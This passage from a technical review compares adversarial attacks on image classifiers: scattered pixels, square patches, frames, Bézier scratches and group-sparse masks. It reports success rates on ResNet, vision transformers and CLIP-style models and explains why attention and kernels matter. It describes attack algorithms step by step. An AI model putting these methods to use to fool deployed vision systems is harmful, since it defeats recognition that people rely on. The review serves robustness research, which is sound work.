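For frames, the search explains the whole shortfall. The gradient attack succeeded on every image with both widths, so a frame that fooled the network always existed, and random search missed some of them. The smallest sufficient frame is unknown, because a width of 2 was enough for every untargeted attack and the paper reports no test of width 1. A frame cannot shrink as gradually as a patch can, so even a frame of width 1 would have 892 pixels, nearly 18 times the scattered budget of 50.

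### Why a border can change the label

A frame leaves the object in plain view, as Zając, Żołna and colleagues stressed when they introduced the attack. A classifier can still mislabel a banana when the whole banana is visible.

Because L is the difference between two scores, an attacker can lower it in two ways. Covering the object removes evidence for the correct class. Adding a pattern elsewhere can supply evidence for another class, and if that evidence is strong enough, the classifier picks that class even though the object is still visible. A frame attacker relies mainly on the second method.

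Changing the border of a photograph directly affects ResNet-50's class scores. The network's last layers reduce the photograph to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, average the cells, and compute every class score from that average. Of the 49 cells, 24 lie along the edge, and each counts as much as a cell in the middle. Each cell also responds to an area much larger than its own square, so the changed pixels affect cells further in as well. A network trained without coloured borders has had no reason to learn to treat them as outside the scene, as a person does.

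VGG has separate weights for each of its 49 cells, so it can give the edge less weight than the centre. This would fit with random search with frames succeeding more often on ResNet, but Croce and colleagues did not test it, and with gradients the attack succeeded everywhere on both networks. The frame attacker also has more values to set, with 5,328 colour values in a frame of width 2 compared with 1,200 in a 20 by 20 patch.

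Other attacks also work without covering the object. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary* (2023) groups frames with the small corner patches of Karmon and colleagues, which also leave the main object uncovered. Both kinds of change are easy to see, but a viewer will usually ignore them.

### The budget is not the need

Sparse-RS, the random search that produced these figures, always changes the maximum number of pixels allowed. If it fools a network by changing 50 pixels, changing only five might have been enough for the same image.

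An older comparison on CIFAR-10 shows the difference. In *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks*, Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest budget at which Sparse-RS fooled a ResNet-18 on every test image that it had classified correctly. Sparse-RS needed 10 pixels per image and changed an average of 29.8 of their 30 colour values. A slower attack by Brendel and Bethge, which makes the change to each image as small as it can, also fooled the network every time but changed only 8.3 values on average. The hardest images set the 10-pixel budget, and most others needed far less. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sparse-RS, because its budget counted pixels rather than colour values, so it gained nothing by leaving a channel unchanged.

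In *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Williams and Li present a black-box attack that keeps searching for smaller successful changes after it first fools the classifier. On an ImageNet photograph, it starts with up to 150 changed pixels and can query the classifier 5,000 times. They report that it succeeds more often than Sparse-RS and changes fewer pixels.

### What newer attacks have found

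The success rates in the table date from 2022, when VGG and ResNet-50 were already old. Scattered attacks have improved since, and researchers have tried them on newer networks. Some of the new results count pixels and others count colour values, which makes a large difference.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, present a white-box attack that looks for the fewest colour values it can change to cause any error. The count of changed values jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value moves, so it has no useful gradient. The attack replaces it with the smooth sum

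Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where i runs over the colour values and σ is 0.001. A value that changes by 1 adds 0.999 to the sum, and a value that changes by 0.01 adds only 0.09. Gradient descent can now lower the classifier's lead and the approximate count together. On its own this tends to leave tiny changes all over the image, so after each step the attack cancels every change below a threshold. The threshold rises while the image fools the classifier and falls while it does not. At the end, the attack returns the successful image with the fewest changed values.

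On ImageNet, the median number of changed values was 5 for a standard ResNet-18 and between 3 and 23 for three networks with extra training for robustness. The network with the median of 23 was a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the image can influence each other directly. The best earlier fast attack needed 58 values on that transformer, so a better search alone cut the apparent minimum by more than half.

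These medians make the networks look slightly weaker than they are, because they cover all test images and count an image that the network already gets wrong as a success with no changes. If a network misclassified a third of clean images, the median number of changes would fool only a quarter of the images it had classified correctly. The success rates that Cinà and colleagues report are also robust errors in the sense used here. For ResNet-18 they were 82.6% with 24 values, 95.9% with 50 and 100% with 150. For the transformer they were 50.7%, 65.1% and 85.8% with the same numbers of values.

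An attacker who may change 24 whole pixels can do at least as well as one who may change 24 colour values, but multiplying a pixel budget by three does not give an equivalent budget of values. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) describes its CIFAR-10 budget of 120 pixels as 360 values, but an attacker free to change any 360 values could alter more than a third of the image's pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) has separate modes for values, pixels and groups of pixels, so its results depend on which one the attack minimises.

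The success rate also depends on whether the limit counts pixels or colour values. When Croce and colleagues let Sparse-RS change 50 pixels, it produced a robust error of 95.8% on ResNet-50, compared with 88.8% for 50 colour values.

Whether a study counts colour values or pixels can even change which attack looks strongest. Cinà and colleagues counted colour values and found σ-zero well ahead of Sparse-RS on ImageNet. With 100 values on ResNet-18, the robust error was 99.7% for σ-zero and 89.3% for Sparse-RS, though Sparse-RS had only 2,000 queries. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts pixels and allows both attacks 10,000 steps. With 50 pixels on a standard ResNet-50, σ-zero left 5.7% of images correctly classified and Sparse-RS left 5.3%. With 20 pixels on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, σ-zero left 19% to 37% and Sparse-RS only 6% to 18%. σ-zero's objective doesn't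 favour putting three changed values into the same pixel, so an image with few changed values can still exceed a limit on pixels.

### A newer pixel count

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also introduces an attack that uses the gradient to propose which pixels to swap but keeps a swap only if it lowers L. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, counting an image as safe only if this attack and all three in Sparse-AutoAttack fail on it. The networks marked "robust" were trained to resist faint changes to every pixel.

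| Network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 15.0% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 9.5% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 16.9% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| XCiT transformer, robust | 42.9% | 23.4% | 11.7% |

A second robust ResNet-50 gave similar results. Robust networks usually get fewer clean images right, so these ResNets' low figures do not mean that the training made them easier to attack. The transformer resisted scattered pixels much better than the others, but it still classified only about one photograph in nine correctly when 100 pixels, 0.2% of the image, were changed.

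The new measurements support the 2022 figures for scattered pixels. Sparse-RS alone, with 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, left the standard ResNet-50 with a robust accuracy of 5.3%, compared with the 4.2% that Croce and colleagues had measured. The new results also allow a better estimate of how many more pixels a patch needs. With 20 scattered pixels, robust accuracy was 15.0%. A standard ResNet-50 classifies roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly without an attack, so this corresponds to a success rate of about 80%. Croce and colleagues reached a similar rate, 82.2%, on ResNet-50 with a 20 by 20 patch and exact gradients. On this comparison, the patch needs nearly 20 times as many pixels, 400 against slightly more than 20.

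The estimate is rough because the two experiments used different images and because it compares four scattered attacks published between 2022 and 2026 with one patch attack from 2020. A stronger patch search would lower the ratio. Together with the earlier results, the estimate suggests that a patch computed for a single image needs roughly 8 to 20 times as many pixels as a scattered attack on these older networks.

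There is less evidence for newer networks, because most recent work on patches has not tried to find the smallest one that works. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) tests ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two families of transformers, and compares attacks using patches of 64 by 64 pixels (4,096 pixels, or 8% of a 224 by 224 image). *IAP* (2025), which tries to make patches hard to see, uses 84 by 84 pixels (7,056 pixels, or 14% of the image) for its main ImageNet comparison, with "toaster" as the target class. These sizes are design choices and provide little evidence of how small a patch could be, particularly since a patch that must also look natural or stay unnoticed cannot freely use the most effective colours.

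*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) varies the patch size, but uses ready-made patches whose contents are not fitted to the image. On a ResNet-18, a patch of 10 by 10 pixels fooled the network on 18% of correctly classified images when placed at random, and on 27% when a program that outlines objects guided the placement. The paper gives the area of this patch as barely 2% of the image, but 100 pixels are 0.2% of a 224 by 224 photograph. A patch of the same size with contents computed for each image could presumably fool the network more often.

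## Is scattering always stronger at the same pixel count?

Croce and colleagues gave their patches at least eight times as many pixels as their scattered attacks. In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) kept the number of pixels the same and varied only their arrangement. Scattered pixels worked best on most of the networks they tested, but a small patch clearly worked best on one.

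### Sixteen pixels in six arrangements

The attacker could change 4, 9 or 16 pixels. In some tests these pixels could lie anywhere, and in others they had to form a row, a column, a diagonal in either direction or a square patch.

Four of the six networks are multimodal models, which learn from images paired with captions. They classify a photograph by comparing it with a caption for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes ("a photo of" followed by the class name) and picking the best match. Three of these models, CLIP-B/32, AltCLIP and GroupViT, use a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square tiles, turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token, and lets every token draw information from all the others. The fourth, ALIGN, uses a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. The other two networks, ResNet-50 and VAN, are convolutional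 classifiers trained only on ImageNet.

The attack was black-box and used differential evolution, the search method that Su and colleagues had used for their one-pixel attack. It starts with 300 random candidates. In each of 100 rounds it makes 300 new ones by the rule

new = best + 0.55 (a − b),

where a and b are two candidates picked at random. It mixes the new candidates with old ones, queries the network, and keeps the best 300 of the 600. The whole search takes about 30,000 queries per image. As a baseline, Botocan and colleagues also drew the same number of candidates purely at random. They attacked 100 correctly classified photographs per network and changed the resized image that enters the network, not the original file.

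In the targeted tests on CLIP, scattered pixels succeeded on 50% of images with 4 pixels and 68% with 16, compared with 33% and 50% for patches. On GroupViT, scattered pixels stayed above 55% at every pixel count, while patches never passed 47%. Scattered pixels were also the best attack on ResNet-50 and VAN, but these models were harder to fool, with success rates of at most 45% and 25%. Patches usually came second. On ResNet-50 and VAN, rows, columns and diagonals did about as well as random guessing.

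Against ALIGN, however, scattering had no clear advantage. With 4 pixels, the patch and the scattered attack were within a point of each other, at about 57%. With 9 pixels, the patch led by 71% to 64%, and with 16 it reached 74%. When any wrong label counted as a success, a 4 by 4 patch covering only 0.02% of the picture fooled ALIGN on 99% of images.

The patch was also slightly more effective than scattered pixels against AltCLIP at 16 pixels, in both the targeted and untargeted tests, although scattered pixels had been more effective at 4 and 9. Botocan and colleagues still conclude that all the transformer-based models are most vulnerable to scattered pixels.

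### What 100 images can show

With 100 photographs, each percentage point is one photograph. If an attack's true success rate is 50%, the measured rate will typically fall between 40% and 60%. Comparing two attacks on the same photographs is more precise, because the difference between their success rates depends only on the photographs where one attack succeeded and the other failed.

On CLIP with 16 pixels, the scattered attack failed on 32 images, so only the patch succeeded on at most 32. If it succeeded on all 32, then only the scattered attack succeeded on 50, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If both attacks succeeded on more of the same images, chance would be a less likely explanation. The gap is probably real, especially as a similar one appeared with 4 pixels.

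The patch's narrow lead on AltCLIP could easily be chance, but its untargeted win on ALIGN is unlikely to be. On ALIGN, the patch missed only one image, while the scattered attack succeeded on roughly 85%. The patch must therefore have fooled about a dozen images that the scattered attack missed, and the scattered attack at most one that the patch missed. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

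### Why a patch can win

Every patch is also a permitted scattered attack, so a successful scattered attack existed on each image that only the patch fooled, but the search did not find one in 30,000 queries. The result on ALIGN therefore measures how hard the search was, not how strong the best scattered attack would be.

The scattered search was harder because it had to set a position and a colour for each of the 16 pixels, which takes 80 numbers. The patch search needed only 50 numbers, two for the position of the whole block and 48 for its colours. Both searches had the same number of queries.

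However, the random baseline shows that the number of settings to tune is only part of the reason. Random patches, which involve no tuning at all, fooled ALIGN on 85% of images in the untargeted test and beat every other random arrangement. If a share q of all random candidates would fool the network on a given image, the chance that at least one of 30,000 does so is

1 − (1 − q)^30,000.

This passes 50% once q exceeds about one in 43,000. On ALIGN, random patches must have been near or above that rate on most images, and random scattered pixels on fewer images.

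A larger fraction of candidates can succeed for a patch attacker than for a scattered-pixel attacker, even if far fewer succeed in total. ALIGN takes images of 289 by 289 pixels, which leaves 82,944 positions for a 2 by 2 patch and about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose four scattered pixels. Suppose, for illustration, that one patch position in a hundred works but only one scattered set in a million. There would then be about two trillion successful scattered sets and only 829 successful patch positions, but a random patch position would be 10,000 times as likely to succeed as a random scattered set.

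So when patches beat scattered pixels, the result shows that keeping the pixels together can make effective changes easier to find. Keeping them together does not help on every network. On GroupViT with 16 pixels, random scattered pixels beat random patches by about 10 points.

The search probably also explains why the success rate of scattered pixels on AltCLIP levelled off between 9 and 16 pixels. An attacker with 16 pixels can always leave seven of them almost unchanged, so nothing about the larger budget should have stopped the best attack from improving. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a similar case on the robust XCiT transformer. When the budget rose from 50 to 100 pixels, robust accuracy fell only from 40.3% to 34.0% under Sparse-RS, but from 26.4% to 14.5% under the paper's own gradient-guided search.

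### Spreading a fixed budget over more tiles

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Patch-Fool*, attacking 2,500 ImageNet photographs with full access to the networks. They divided each photograph into 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, the same tiles that the transformer DeiT-S turns into tokens, then fixed the number of changed pixels and varied how many tiles those pixels could occupy. Confining the pixels to one tile is a looser constraint than a patch because they need not touch each other, but with the larger pixel budget they fill almost the whole tile. The table gives robust accuracy.

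| Changed pixels | Network | 1 tile | 4 tiles | 16 tiles | 32 tiles | 128 tiles | All tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (0.05%) | DeiT-S | 69.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 69.0% | 68.4% |
| 25 (0.05%) | ResNet-50 | 57.0% | 48.0% | 39.8% | 38.5% | 44.8% | 49.2% |
| 251 (0.5%) | DeiT-S | 7.9% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| 251 (0.5%) | ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 6.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

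Spreading the pixels over a moderate number of tiles made the attack stronger, or at least no weaker, in every row. Spreading them further often weakened the measured attack, but it cannot weaken the best possible attack, because an attacker who may use all 196 tiles can still use only 32. With 25 pixels and all 196 tiles allowed, ResNet-50's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 38.5%, but the measured accuracy was 49.2%. The search missed a successful change on at least 10.7% of the photographs, more than 260 of them. The search also accounts for at least part of the flattening on DeiT-S, which Fu and colleagues interpret as a sign that transformers resist widely spread changes.

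Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, compared one 16 by 16 patch with 256 scattered pixels on eight networks and 300 photographs. The scattered attack left lower robust accuracy on seven of the eight networks. The gap was widest on a Wide ResNet (1.3% for scattered pixels against 26.6% for the patch) and a ResNet-101 (23.6% against 49.5%). It was narrower on most of the transformers, such as a standard one with 6.0% against 13.6%. The exception was a transformer with larger input images, where the patch left 1.3% and the scattered pixels 3.3%, a difference of about six photographs. Joshi and colleagues chose the pixels by the size of the gradient at each, which is often a poor guide to the effect of a large change. A better search would therefore probably widen the scattered attack's lead.

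### Do convolution kernels favour patches?

Botocan and colleagues attribute the result on ALIGN to the way convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels. With a 3 by 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, a single changed pixel affects nine outputs. Nine changed pixels far apart affect 81 outputs, but each output depends on only one of them. A 3 by 3 patch affects 25 outputs, and for the central one, the attacker controls all nine input pixels, or 27 colour values instead of three. The attacker can match those values to the kernel's weights and change that output much more than a single pixel could.

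This plausibly explains why small patches work well. In support, Botocan and colleagues note that the patch's success rate rose sharply from 4 to 9 pixels, the size of a 3 by 3 kernel, but only slightly from 9 to 16. They suggest that an attacker might infer a network's kernel size from such a jump.

The evidence for this is thin because it rests on three patch sizes and differences of a few images. The first step also more than doubled the number of pixels, while the second did not. A stronger objection is that ResNet-50 also relies on 3 by 3 kernels, yet scattered pixels still did better on it than patches. Fu and colleagues similarly found that spreading the pixels helped more against ResNet-50 than against DeiT-S. Something about ALIGN favours patches, but its convolutional encoder cannot be the whole explanation. A proper test would change the kernel size in otherwise identical networks,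 which Botocan and colleagues did not do.

They offer a related explanation for VAN, the hardest of the six models to fool. VAN uses dilated convolutions, whose kernels have gaps between the pixels they combine, so a compact patch fills less of any one kernel. This too is conjecture. VAN differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways, and scattered pixels also did badly against it.

Training can matter as much as architecture. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained the same small ResNet with different techniques for rescaling its weights and internal values. A patch fooled it on 51.3% of images with one technique and 71.1% with two. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), a Swin transformer's robust accuracy against 20 scattered pixels on CIFAR-10 was 0.1%, 43.2% or 58.9%, depending on which of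 three versions of adversarial training was used. Because training can change results this much, a comparison of six ready-made models cannot isolate the effect of a kernel or a token.

The same difficulty affects another finding by Botocan and colleagues, that multimodal models are easier to fool than the two ImageNet classifiers. They suspect the cause is training on captions without a fixed list of classes. But the multimodal models also get many more ImageNet photographs wrong, so more of their correct classifications may be correct by only a small margin. Accuracy alone does not explain robustness either, since GroupViT got only 32% of photographs right yet ranked second among the four for robustness.

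### Do scattered pixels corrupt more tokens?

Botocan and colleagues propose that scattered pixels are more effective against transformers because they damage many tokens, while a small patch damages only one or a few. CLIP-B/32 divides an image into 49 tiles of 32 by 32 pixels. Sixteen pixels placed at random fall into about 14 of these tiles, while a 4 by 4 patch touches at most four.

The number of damaged tokens does not seem to explain when scattering helps. If it did, scattering should help at least as much on AltCLIP, which has 256 tiles, each 14 pixels wide, so 16 random pixels usually touch 15 or 16 of them. Yet AltCLIP is the transformer on which the patch caught up. Damaging more tokens also made little difference on DeiT-S, where robust accuracy with 25 changed pixels stayed between 65% and 69% whether the attack could use one tile or all 196. A better search might find a larger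 benefit from spreading the pixels.

The share of a single token that the attacker controls may matter more. A 4 by 4 patch covers 1.6% of a tile in CLIP-B/32 and 8% of one in AltCLIP, which might help explain why patches did relatively better on AltCLIP. Joshi and colleagues varied this share by changing the size of the attacked blocks. Transformers held up as well as ResNets or better when the blocks were smaller than a token, but became the weaker networks as the blocks approached token size.

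### What happens when a patch fills a token

A patch that exactly covers a tile is more effective against a transformer than against a convolutional network. Gu and colleagues trained DeiT-small and ResNet-50 with identical settings and let the attacker change one tile of 16 by 16 pixels. The patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. This result compares two networks under the same attack, so it is consistent with the finding that scattered pixels are usually stronger than patches when both are used against the same transformer.

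Gu and colleagues trace the weakness to attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. Token i takes a weighted average of all tokens, with the weight of token j given by

αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(Zᵢₘ),

where Z is a score for how well the two match. Because of the exponential, one high score can crowd out the rest. If an image has 197 tokens, and 196 of them score 0 while the attacked one scores 8, the attacked token receives 94% of the weight. It can then dominate what every other token passes on to the next layer. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, show this effect in an object detector, where a patch drew the attention of all the detector's queries to one token and the detector missed the remaining objects. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on defences, still describes patch attacks on transformers in the same terms.

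Unlike the explanations based on kernel size and on the number of damaged tokens, this one has been through several tests in which researchers changed one thing and watched the result:

- Gu and colleagues moved finished patches. On DeiT-tiny, a shift of one pixel cut the success rate to 2.5%, but a shift of 16 pixels, which placed the patch exactly over the next tile, left it at 29%. On ResNet-18 both figures were below 1%.
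- They also computed patches for random positions, where each could cover parts of several tiles. Success on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still well above the figure for ResNet-50.
- They divided the scores Z by a constant greater than 1 before taking exponentials, which evens out the weights. With a constant of 2, the 94% in the example above would drop to 22%. This made DeiT harder to fool and hardly changed its accuracy on clean images.
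- Fu and colleagues changed the attack instead, rewarding patches that attracted attention. Robust accuracy on the larger DeiT-B fell from 22.1% to 19.0%.

The shift test matters for anyone placing a patch in a real scene, and *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) addresses patches that must work without exact alignment. Together, the tests are good evidence that attention helps patches that fill a token succeed. They provide much less evidence about a 4 by 4 patch inside a much larger tile, and none of them compares a patch with the same number of scattered pixels.

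Gu and colleagues also found that Swin transformers resisted a single patch about as well as convolutional networks did. They suspect that one tile cannot capture all the attention in a Swin transformer because tokens exchange information only within local windows, but they did not test this by changing the windows. Mixer, a network that uses tiles but no attention, was about as resistant as a ResNet. This fits their explanation, although Mixer differs from DeiT in more than attention.

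Researchers have studied this question less in newer encoders. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* used its own training method on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer. Against 20 scattered pixels, ConvNeXt kept 78.6% robust accuracy and Swin 58.9%. The paper attributes Swin's lower figure partly to the difficulty of training transformers on small datasets. It did not test patches of the same size, so its results cannot show whether patches would be more effective than scattered pixels against either network.

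## What lies between a single patch and free pixels?

Attackers who control several small blocks, a row of pixels or a thin line fall between the patch attacker and the scattered-pixel attacker. Their results help explain why a patch needs so many more pixels than a scattered attack. A patch's pixels must touch each other and form a compact square, and either requirement could account for the difference.

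### Counting groups that overlap

A group-sparse attack is limited to g groups, and counting them is easy if they do not overlap. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) divides the image into m separate groups and counts those that contain any change:

‖δ‖₂,₀ = |{i : ‖δ_Gᵢ‖ ≠ 0}|,

where δ_Gᵢ is the part of the change that lies in group i.

This count fails for patches, which can overlap. A pixel in the middle of an image belongs to nine different 3 by 3 blocks. Changing that one pixel would therefore count as nine groups, although a single block covers it. Zhong and Liu use the group L0 norm instead, which is the smallest number of groups that together cover every changed pixel. If S is the set of changed pixels,

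Ω₀(δ) = min { n : some n groups from the list together contain S }.

Suppose all six pixels in a strip have changed, and every run of three neighbouring pixels is a group. The fewest runs that cover the strip are the two starting at pixels 1 and 4, so the norm is 2. On a strip, one can find the smallest cover by working from left to right. This method doesn't work on a picture, because the best place for one block depends on where the others go. Finding the smallest cover is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard in general. An attack that had to check this norm after every step would be very slow.

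Zhong and Liu avoid the calculation by letting the attack choose the groups first. A binary group mask v has one entry per group, set to 1 if the attack may change that group. The chosen groups are one way of covering the changed pixels, so the norm is at most the number of 1s in v. Allowing at most g 1s in v therefore keeps the attack within the constraint. This limit still allows every permitted attack, because any change with a norm of at most g can be covered by at most g groups.

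Overlaps can still waste part of the budget during the search, as the run starting at pixel 2 does in the example. The waste is small when there are few groups. Zhong and Liu found that with fewer than five 3 by 3 patches, the true norm averaged more than 95% of the number of groups in use.

### From a group mask to a pixel mask

The structured version of Sparse-PGD combines colours p with a pixel mask m as the scattered version does, but m now comes from the group mask:

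m = min(TConv(v, k), 1).

The kernel k is a small grid of 0s and 1s that gives the shape of one group. TConv (transposed convolution) places a copy of k on the image wherever v has a 1 and adds the copies together. Taking the minimum with 1 reduces any larger sum to 1.

Suppose the image is 4 by 4 pixels and k is a 2 by 2 block of 1s. The block has three possible positions in each direction, so v is a 3 by 3 grid. Choosing the top left position and the central one gives:

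```
v          TConv(v, k)    m
1 0 0      1 1 0 0        1 1 0 0
0 1 0      1 2 1 0        1 1 1 0
0 0 0      0 1 1 0        0 1 1 0
           0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
```

The two blocks share a pixel, so the attack changes seven pixels instead of eight.

The constraint depends on the kernel. A 1 by 1 kernel gives scattered pixels, an r by r kernel full of 1s gives up to g square patches, and a kernel as wide as the image gives whole rows. Zhong and Liu also use kernels shaped like stars and letters.

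The attack chooses groups by score, just as the scattered version chooses pixels. It updates each group's score using the sum of the gradients at the pixels the group covers. In the example, the score for the top left position depends on the four pixels in that corner. The calculation ignores the step that turns 2s into 1s, so the shared pixel counts towards both blocks.

### Rows, pairs of patches and single patches

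Zhong and Liu tried these patterns on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They tested standard networks, networks trained with Sparse-PGD against scattered pixels, and networks trained against the same pattern as the attack. The table gives the lowest robust accuracy that any of their attacks reached.

| Images | Pattern | Pixels | Standard network | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on this pattern |
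|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scattered | 20 | 0.0% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | One row | 32 | 1.0% | 54.6% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two 3 × 3 patches | 18 | 1.7% | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | One 5 × 5 patch | 25 | 1.7% | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | Scattered | 200 | 0.0% | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | One row | 224 | 5.2% | 65.8% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | Two 10 × 10 patches | 200 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 35.8% |
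| ImageNet-100 | One 14 × 14 patch | 196 | – | 10.2% | 39.6% |

The entry is missing because its printed results repeat the CIFAR-10 figures for 5 by 5 patches and cannot have come from a test on 500 images.

Every pattern worked on the standard networks. The structured attacks had success rates of 98% to 99% on CIFAR-10 and 94% to 95% on ImageNet-100, compared with 100% for scattered pixels. With so few images left to fool, these results show little about which pattern is stronger.

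The results for the networks trained on scattered pixels look impossible at first. On ImageNet-100, the network kept 61.2% accuracy against 200 scattered pixels but only 10.0% against two patches that also cover 200 pixels. Any pair of patches is a permitted scattered attack, so the network's true robust accuracy against 200 scattered pixels is at most 10.0%. The scattered attacks must have missed a successful change on about half of the 500 photographs. On CIFAR-10, two 3 by 3 patches change only 18 pixels, which is within the limit of 20, so the true figure there is at most 46.7% instead of 61.7%. (This assumes that the same networks appear in both sets of tests, as their identical accuracies on clean images suggest.)

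Restricting the attack to blocks evidently narrowed the search enough to find some changes that the scattered attacks had missed. Anyone who reports robustness to scattered pixels should therefore also test with patches of the same total size, since patches give a valid upper limit on that robustness and can be much easier to compute.

Rows were the least effective structured pattern against both of these trained networks, even though they had the most pixels of any pattern. The attacker has only 32 rows to choose from on CIFAR-10 and 224 on ImageNet-100, and the pixels it can change must stretch across the full width of the picture.

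It is less clear whether one patch or two make the stronger attack. On ImageNet-100, the network trained on scattered pixels did almost equally well against both, with a difference of one photograph in 500. On CIFAR-10, the single patch was much stronger, but it covered 25 pixels and the pair covered only 18.

Zhong and Liu also limited how far each colour value could move, which turns the pattern into a faint watermark. With an 18 by 18 circle of 208 pixels, the standard ImageNet-100 network had 44.2% robust accuracy when values could move by up to 8 out of 255, and 8.8% when they could move by up to 64. With a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels, it had only 2.0% even at the lower limit. An attacker can therefore make up for weaker colour changes by covering a larger area, but has no reason to do so with the other attacks in this comparison.

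### Dozens of tiny patches

Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin (2024), in *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information*, find small patches by starting with a change to the whole picture and gradually removing pixels. The attack works as follows:

1. Optimise the colours of all the pixels still in use with 100 steps of PGD.
2. Keep random subsets of the changed pixels, restore the rest, and record the classifier's loss each time.
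3. Score each pixel by the average loss over the subsets that kept it.
4. Discard the pixels with the lowest scores, leaving about half, and repeat until the budget is met.

To get patches, the attack adds up the scores inside every possible block and takes the block with the highest total. It then sets that block's scores to zero and looks for the next one. During step 1 it also switches pixels off at random, so that the change does not depend too heavily on pixels that the attack will soon remove.

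The largest budget on a 224 by 224 image was 224 pixels, enough for 56 patches of 2 by 2 or 14 patches of 4 by 4. On a standard ResNet-50 and on Inception-v3, another convolutional network, attacks with 128 scattered pixels succeeded on every image. The 2 by 2 patches did somewhat worse, about as well as GreedyFool, the best earlier scattered-pixel attack in the comparison. The 4 by 4 patches also did worse than the scattered pixels. On a ResNet-50 trained to resist faint changes, the scattered-pixel attack needed all 224 pixels to succeed on every image, and both kinds of patch did much worse.

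The best attack with 2 by 2 patches can never be weaker than the best with 4 by 4 patches, because each 4 by 4 patch consists of four 2 by 2 ones. The experiment measures how much weaker one method's attack becomes when it has to use larger blocks. Part of that loss may come from the method itself. Nemcovsky and colleagues note that their scores are most accurate when the attack depends on individually important pixels rather than on pixels that work well together. Neighbouring pixels in a block can form an edge or a texture together, so the scores may be less reliable for larger blocks. The patches may also overlap and so change fewer pixels than the budget allows.

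The study does not test a single patch of about 224 pixels, so it cannot show how much of a scattered attack's advantage the 2 by 2 patches recover.

### Scratches

A scratch can separate the effect of touching from the effect of compactness, because its pixels form a connected line but not a block. Giulivi, Jere and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scratches*, draw lines one pixel wide along Bézier curves, which designers use for smooth shapes:

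B(t) = (1 − t)² P₀ + 2(1 − t)t P₁ + t² P₂, for t from 0 to 1.

The curve runs from P₀ to P₂ and bends towards P₁. With P₀ = (0, 0), P₁ = (50, 100) and P₂ = (100, 0), it reaches (50, 50) halfway. Each scratch has one colour, chosen from the eight extreme ones, so nine numbers describe it, two for each point and three for the colour. If a curve is longer than the budget allows, the attack cuts it short.

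The search is black-box, with 10,000 queries per image. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, using ImageNet. Giulivi and colleagues took the patch result from Croce and colleagues.

| Attack | Pixels allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 400 | 99.9% |
| Three scratches | 399 | 97.9% |
| 20 × 20 patch | 400 | 79.5% |
| Scattered pixels | 50 | 83.9% |
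| One scratch | 50 | 55.8% |

At about 400 pixels, three scratches come within two points of scattered pixels and do 18 points better than the patch. At 50 pixels, one scratch does much worse than scattered pixels. The real gap is probably wider, because Croce and colleagues reached 94.6% with 50 scattered pixels on the same kind of network with the same number of queries.

Part of the scratches' lead over the patch comes from the search method. Giulivi and colleagues used an evolutionary optimiser, and their success rate with three scratches fell to 83.6% when they switched to random search, which the patch attack also uses. But even a patch attack with exact gradients reached only 82.2% on ResNet-50 in tests by Croce and colleagues, almost 16 points below the evolutionary scratch attack, which uses no gradients.

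The result for a single scratch shows that the need to keep pixels connected is not the main limitation of a patch. With one scratch and a limit of 400 pixels, the attack succeeded on 89.6% of images and changed only 187 pixels on average. The scratch did better than the 20 by 20 patch with less than half as many pixels, even though it was one connected piece in a single colour.

A likely reason is that a line reaches across more of the picture. A line of 187 pixels can span most of a 224 by 224 picture, while a block with more than twice as many pixels is only 20 pixels wide. If the useful pixels are spread out, the line is more likely to cross some of them. Giulivi and colleagues suggest instead that curves introduce patterns that convolutional networks are sensitive to. Curvature seems to matter little, since three straight lines succeeded on 96.3% of images. Varied colours matter even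 less, since three scratches that had to share one colour succeeded on 97.6%.

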